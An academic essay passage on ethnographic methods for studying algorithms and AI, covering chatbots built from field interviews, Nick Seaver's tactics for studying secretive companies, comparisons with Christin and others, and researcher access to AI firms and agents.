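Ethnographers have also used generative AI. Søltoft, Kocksch and Munk (2024), in *Synthetic Interlocutors*, built chatbots from the interviews and field notes of three Danish research projects. Their software stored the text in a database as numerical representations. When someone typed a question, it retrieved the most similar passage, and a language model rewrote that passage as an answer. They ran small open models on their own machines because European privacy law prevented them from sending the material to OpenAI.

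The early versions were poor interviewees. One answered as if it were applying for a job, and others ended the conversation abruptly or attributed an interviewee's words to the interviewer. The researchers had to write instructions to prevent each fault. Today's far stronger models would probably avoid most of these mistakes.

The most interesting failure was in a project on cybersecurity in 30 small and medium-sized companies. The interviewees were embarrassed. They forgot the names of security measures, avoided questions and asked the ethnographer not to judge them as they typed passwords like "123456". The chatbot gave complete answers in correct terminology, because it filled gaps in the interviews with general knowledge from its training. A stronger model would supply even more of the right terms, so better technology might not solve this. The researchers learned from the contrast that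 the hesitation was itself a finding, because it showed how uneasy people were about security.

Another chatbot drew on about 3,000 short interviews about films in development. When asked for a new idea for a film about love, it proposed one about a pill that makes people fall in love. The researchers suspected that the model had made this up, until someone recognised it as a real project and described the plot. In this case the software served as a shared memory for a team in which nobody had seen all the material.

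Søltoft and colleagues hoped to "prolong" their encounters with the field, which recalls Christin's remark that the drama study never really ended. But drama creators could start new feuds and change their minds about the researchers, while a chatbot built from old interviews can only recombine them and add what its model already contains. It can't show that fieldwork has reached saturation, and its agreement with the interviews isn't independent evidence, because its answers come from them. The paper cites Nick Seaver's work on algorithms but not Christin's, so it is better read as a parallel development than as an extension of her strategy.

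Stillman's *When Informants Are Not Human* (2026) goes further and proposes treating algorithms, archives and AI outputs as "non-human informants". To study r/Antiwork, a Reddit community of 2.9 million members devoted to criticism of work, Stillman combines long participant observation with archives and small language models, which help to find posts that existing theories do not explain. The framework builds on the sociologist Michael Burawoy's extended case method, in which researchers use such anomalies to revise a theory. The researcher remains responsible for every interpretation, and the software is not meant to replace immersion.

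The word "informant" is still risky. An ethnographer can ask a Reddit moderator how she knows something and watch whether she acts on it. A language model that summarises her posts has never moderated anything, and its account may depend on how the researcher phrased the request. Cuellar and Moreno-Martínez found in *Beyond the Tool* that small changes to the prompt changed how GPT classified the sentiment of YouTube comments. Anyone who uses such output as evidence should at least vary the wording of the prompt, report how much the results change and read a sample of the comments.

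In *Interpretivism and AI* (2026), Friese raises a related objection to computational versions of grounded theory, the research tradition from which ethnographers took the idea of saturation. Some proponents of these versions say the aim was always to "measure" meaning. Friese, who trained in grounded theory, argues that measurement can help interpretation but is a different activity. She cites Noortje Marres's 2020 article on situational analytics, an interpretative method for studying situations in computational settings, but nothing by Christin. Christin's article does not cite Marres, so she and Marres appear to have worked separately on related problems in the same year.

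Friese's distinction also applies to the drama channels. Software could count how often a kind of quarrel recurs in the interviews, but the researchers would still have to decide which quarrels were of the same kind.

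## Seaver's tactics, other approaches and the limits of fieldwork

Christin took the idea of sharing practical tactics from Nick Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University who did his fieldwork among people building music recommendation systems. In his 2017 article "Algorithms as culture" in *Big Data & Society*, Seaver first asks what social scientists are studying when they say they study algorithms, and he ends with a set of tactics.

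### What Seaver means by an algorithm

Introductory computer science courses define an algorithm as a sequence of well-defined operations, like a recipe. A search engine or a film recommender looks very different, since many people work on it and keep changing it. In Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), Seaver says that some critical scholars went back to the textbook definition so that engineers couldn't dismiss them as ignorant. He thinks this was a mistake, because that definition helps computer scientists work out how efficiently a program will run but leaves out the effects on people that social scientists care about. Engineers also use the word loosely among themselves, and nobody objects. His own starting definition of an algorithm is "whatever someone says it is".

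Seaver calls algorithms "multiples" because one system can be several things at once. His example is a dating website. A user guesses how the matching works and changes her behaviour accordingly. Her guess may be wrong, but the site personalises its results, so her behaviour affects what it does, and the engineers have to take such behaviour into account when they next adjust the system. Seaver borrows from the philosopher Annemarie Mol the idea that people "enact" different versions of a thing through what they do with it. The user and the engineer coordinate their versions loosely, and he denies that they are both working on one underlying object.

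Seaver also argues that algorithms are culture, rather than objects within it. Carrigan (2019) explains in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* that if algorithms are "in" culture, they have a space of their own, from which they shape culture and can be shaped by it. Seaver sees no such separate space. Facebook's news feed, for example, results from many human decisions, and if it works differently next week, that will be because people chose to change it.

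Seaver's objection to audits follows from this, since comparing inputs with outputs is another way of enacting an algorithm, in this case as a black box. But Seaver adds, in a passage that Carrigan quotes, that auditors are not to blame for the secrecy because they are responding to companies' efforts to hide how their systems operate, which makes the objection fairly mild. ProPublica's reporters, for example, would have lacked the formula for COMPAS however they thought about the algorithm.

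Seaver's definition of an algorithm has a drawback. He accepts that the dater's theory may be technically wrong, which implies that the algorithm works in some way that doesn't depend on what the dater believes. A mistaken belief can change a system that learns from its users, but a defendant's beliefs about a score don't change it if it is calculated from a fixed formula.

### Tactics for studying closed companies

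Most of Seaver's tactics are ways of dealing with secrecy. He does not think secrecy is a new problem for ethnographers, who have also studied Freemasons and stage magicians.

The best known tactic is scavenging, or collecting scraps of evidence from many places. It draws on the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's research among nuclear weapons scientists (inkdroid, 2018). Seaver heard industry gossip in off-the-record chats with engineers and compared it with press releases and the engineers' social media posts. He also read mailing lists and patent applications, went to hackathons, and listened in conference hallways as people from different companies found ways to talk despite their duties of confidentiality. He advises researchers to record how they got each piece of information, because a refusal or a non-disclosure agreement is also evidence about the field.

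Seaver says scavenging suits researchers interested in the lasting "cultural worlds" around algorithms, but not those who want to know how one algorithm was set up at a particular moment.

Seaver also treats interviews, and the work of arranging them, as fieldwork. Some interviewees kept to the company line at first and opened up after several meetings. He liked to ask engineers to explain basic techniques he already understood, because people tend to use comparisons when they teach. Social Science Space reports that engineers compared their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing. These comparisons could matter in practice, since someone who thinks of the job as gardening might tolerate an odd recommendation that someone who thinks of it as policing would remove.

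Seaver treats corporate statements as examples of "heteroglossia", the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for the presence of several voices in one text. Outsiders write that "Facebook" has said something, when the words may have come from a founder, an engineering team or a social media intern. Contradictions between statements can therefore reveal disagreements within a company.

His last warning is about irony. He suspects that critics sometimes call programmers naive or hyper-rational because they missed a joke. A researcher who likes the engineers can make the opposite mistake and explain away almost any remark as irony. What the engineers go on to build is a better guide to their beliefs than their remarks are.

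### Brad and the radio team

In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver (2018) describes an engineer called Brad at Whisper, a music recommendation company. Brad and five colleagues built the software that turns a song, album or artist into an endless playlist of similar music. Seaver asked how he knew whether the software was working, and Brad said he listened to it.

Brad would adjust the weight of a feature such as tempo or popularity, enter some songs and listen to the results. If he liked them, he asked a teammate to listen, and then the whole team and its product manager might try the new version. If it was promising, it went to everyone in the company and to small groups of users as a test, and then to all users. Somebody could reject it at any stage. For example, the product manager might reverse the change if the test users listened less.

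An audit of the finished playlists might show that the software favours popular artists, but not that an engineer had tried a different weighting and disliked what he heard. Seaver uses the case to argue that people make small choices throughout these systems, even those that learn from data. He gives a more serious example from 2015, when Google Photos labelled a picture of two African American friends as "gorillas". Google removed the label within a day of a complaint. According to a later report in *Wired*, its engineers had simply blocked the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. Someone who thought of the software as autonomous could not explain the change.

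Seaver probably would not have found Brad's routine by scavenging alone. His interviewer in Musicology Now (2023) understood that he had interned at a couple of music recommendation companies. Seaver himself describes going to conferences with the people he studied, visiting their labs and spending stretches of time in their offices. He defends this "patchwork" as a suitable method for a scattered subject, but his best evidence came from the work he did inside the companies.

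### Where Christin differs

Christin calls Seaver one of the few ethnographers to study algorithms explicitly, and says she is building on his approach. She adopts his advice to share concrete tactics, recommends scavenging and reading corporate material closely, and agrees that researchers should look beyond the code.

Christin and Seaver define algorithms differently, however. Christin defines an algorithm as step-by-step instructions for a computer, which is close to the definition Seaver rejects, and her newsroom comparison depends on this definition. She could say that New York and Paris used the same click counter because she meant the software. If an algorithm were whatever people say it is, the two newsrooms would have had different algorithms, and her comparison would have held nothing constant.

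The two also disagree about what counts as a participant. Christin follows Callon in describing people and software in the same vocabulary, which makes it easier to notice when software has effects that nobody chose. Seaver considers treating machine-learning systems as actors in their own right, but replies that there are many human decisions behind any algorithmic one. His approach makes it harder to forget who is responsible.

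Seaver and Christin also do fieldwork differently. Seaver mostly studied people who build algorithms, and moved between sites as access allowed. Christin's main examples are users, such as journalists and judges, and she compares organisations systematically. Seaver complains that critics talk as if Google search, predictive policing and high-frequency trading all shared one logic. Christin's comparisons are a good way to test such claims, and Seaver's tactics include nothing equivalent.

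### Ecologies and engine hoods

Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, doubts that calling algorithms culture solves the problem of definition, because "culture" is just as vague. He jokes that anthropology is itself an algorithm that outputs "culture" whatever the input. He also suggests that coded rules may fit awkwardly with theories of culture. Pierre Bourdieu taught social scientists not to mistake regularities in what people do for rules they follow, but software does contain rules.

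Schinkel instead proposes studying "algorithmic ecologies", the webs of relations in which algorithms operate. He suggests five ways to approach them: imaginaries (what people hope for and fear from the technology), infrastructures, interfaces, identities (the kinds of person a system allows for), and investments and interests. A researcher following Schinkel would map these connections as well as doing ethnography. In the newsroom case, this would mean asking how editors respond to the click counter, and also who profits from it and where its data goes.

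Schinkel's remarks on ChatGPT in universities show what this approach can add. Teachers worried about plagiarism, but Schinkel points out that the problem depends on an existing infrastructure of digital tests and grades. An ethnographer working among worried teachers might take that infrastructure for granted. But it is hard to decide where to stop, since almost anything can belong to an ecology. "Ecology" is also no more precise than "culture", while Seaver at least tells the researcher to look for people making decisions.

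In Lee and Björklund Larsen's *How should we theorize algorithms?* (2019), the authors compare approaches instead of proposing a new one. They use the image of a car's engine hood to describe five "ideal types", which they deliberately exaggerate. Applied to a court's risk score, these would lead to different research:

| Ideal type | What the researcher would do | Risk, according to Lee and Björklund Larsen |
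|---|---|---|
| Under the hood | Analyse the politics of the score's design | Losing sight of what people do with it |
| Above the hood | Watch lawyers and judges argue over what a score means | Leaving out what the software does |
| Hoods in relations | Trace how the formula, the data and the staff affect one another | Ignoring power and weaker groups |
| Lives around hoods | Follow defendants whose lives the risk categories have disrupted | Missing the detail of daily interaction |
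| Mobile mechanics | Question their own assumptions about courts and programmers | None given |

Malte Ziewitz's "algorithmic walk" illustrates the view from above the hood. He and a friend wrote strict rules for which way to turn at junctions in Oxford, and were soon arguing about what the rules required. Seaver's work with David Moats is an example of the last type. They tried to set up an experiment with computer scientists on using quantitative tools for social criticism, and ended up confronting their own assumptions.

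Christin's use of Callon and Latour places her mainly in the third type. But Lee and Björklund Larsen also criticise scholars who want to go "beyond" opening the black box to study practice and culture. They argue that in actor-network theory the box already contains social relations, so going beyond it wrongly separates the social from the technical. They wrote this before Christin's article and were criticising another author, but her subtitle is "beyond the black box". The criticism partly applies to her, because she writes far more about staff than about formulas, though a researcher without the formula can't trace the relations inside it.

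### Getting into AI companies

Christin concedes that lack of access seriously limits fieldwork, especially at companies that build algorithms. She hopes that companies and universities will find ways to allow access. For the meantime, she quotes the anthropologist Ulf Hannerz's remark that ethnography is "an art of the possible".

Christin later helped test what researchers can learn without entering the companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. They found some interviewees through LinkedIn's recommendations, much as Christin had used YouTube's. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice.

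The interviews revealed a lot about how the companies worked. Ethics staff often had no authority to delay a product, and teams tended to consult them shortly before a launch. Engineers wanted a numerical target for fairness, but often there wasn't one. One intern had three bosses in three months because of constant reorganisation. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to improve their product. Several people described raising concerns as a risk to their careers.

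But interviews cannot replace observation. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company. There was reason to doubt him, because academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. An observer at his launch meetings could have found out whether his staff never raised such problems or raised them and were overruled. The study also covers mainly one side, since only four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Interviewing gets round the access problem for studying ethics workers' experiences, but much less so for studying the decisions they were trying to influence.

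Some researchers do gain inside access. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographer joined a team developing a language model, attended its daily meetings and could read its Slack channels and emails. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studies a company whose AI governance officer was the paper's first author. The company checked the manuscript for confidential information but had no say over the findings. Because employees may speak carefully to a colleague in that role, an outside researcher helped run the workshop.

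The leading AI companies have recently opened up more, but to model evaluators rather than ethnographers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants evaluators who are independent and expert in assessing frontier models, and most ethnographers lack that expertise.

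Embedded evaluators and ethnographers do study some of the same things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Whether staff follow a safety procedure when a deadline is near is a classic question for ethnographers.

METR's terms of access would suit ethnographers less well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review, although it made no redactions. For METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions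 about risk. An ethnographer would lose more from such redactions, because in Christin's approach the detailed description is the explanation.

### What people do when agents do the work

The second limit is full automation. Christin considers drones, high-frequency trading and online advertising, where systems interact with one another and there may be nobody to observe. She argues that ethnographers still find people in the "cracks" of such systems, designing, maintaining and repairing them. Seaver makes the same point when he tells readers who can't see a human in the loop to "look for a bigger loop".

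This is true but uninformative, because a large enough loop will always include at least the person who switched the system on. More useful questions are how often people intervene, what they know when they do, and whether they could change the result.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, make these questions pressing. Christin's claim still holds in its basic form as long as people choose the agents' tasks and decide whether to accept the results, because ethnographers can observe people doing both.

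Seaver's picture of people making small choices at every step fits less well when an AI agent works alone on a long task, because the agent makes many choices that an engineer like Brad would once have made. Suppose an agent tried hundreds of playlist settings overnight and gave Brad the best three. He would still listen and choose, but he would never hear the others, and an ethnographer sitting beside him would see only his final choice.

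Ethnographers can still observe how people assign work to agents, check it and deal with failures. Checking may reveal the most, since a researcher who reruns an agent's experiment exercises a different kind of control from one who skims a summary. Even insiders can find AI's overall effect hard to judge. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

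Plenty of human work also takes place outside the laboratories. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how two doctoral students worked regular shifts in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks, before building an AI agent for it. They recorded delays, uncertainty and constant switching between tools. A later ethnographer studying refraction would need a record of work before the agent was introduced, which such notes would provide. For *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), researchers spent eight months at sites in Dhaka and Jashore studying the Bangladeshi platform workers whose labour supports AI systems.

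Individual use of AI is also hard to observe, because each person gets different answers in a private conversation. *Configuration Work* (2025) describes a method in which participants bring their chat logs and memories of work to a studio and follow exercises designed to make the AI's role easier to see. The method depends on what people are willing to bring and takes place outside the workplace, but it gives researchers material they could not get by watching people use AI.

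An ethnographer studying research agents could follow a single task from the person who assigned it to the person who accepted the result, and compare their accounts with the agent's log. This would show where human judgement still made a difference. It would also require the company's permission, so as AI companies automate more of their research, the second limit increasingly becomes a problem of access, like the first.
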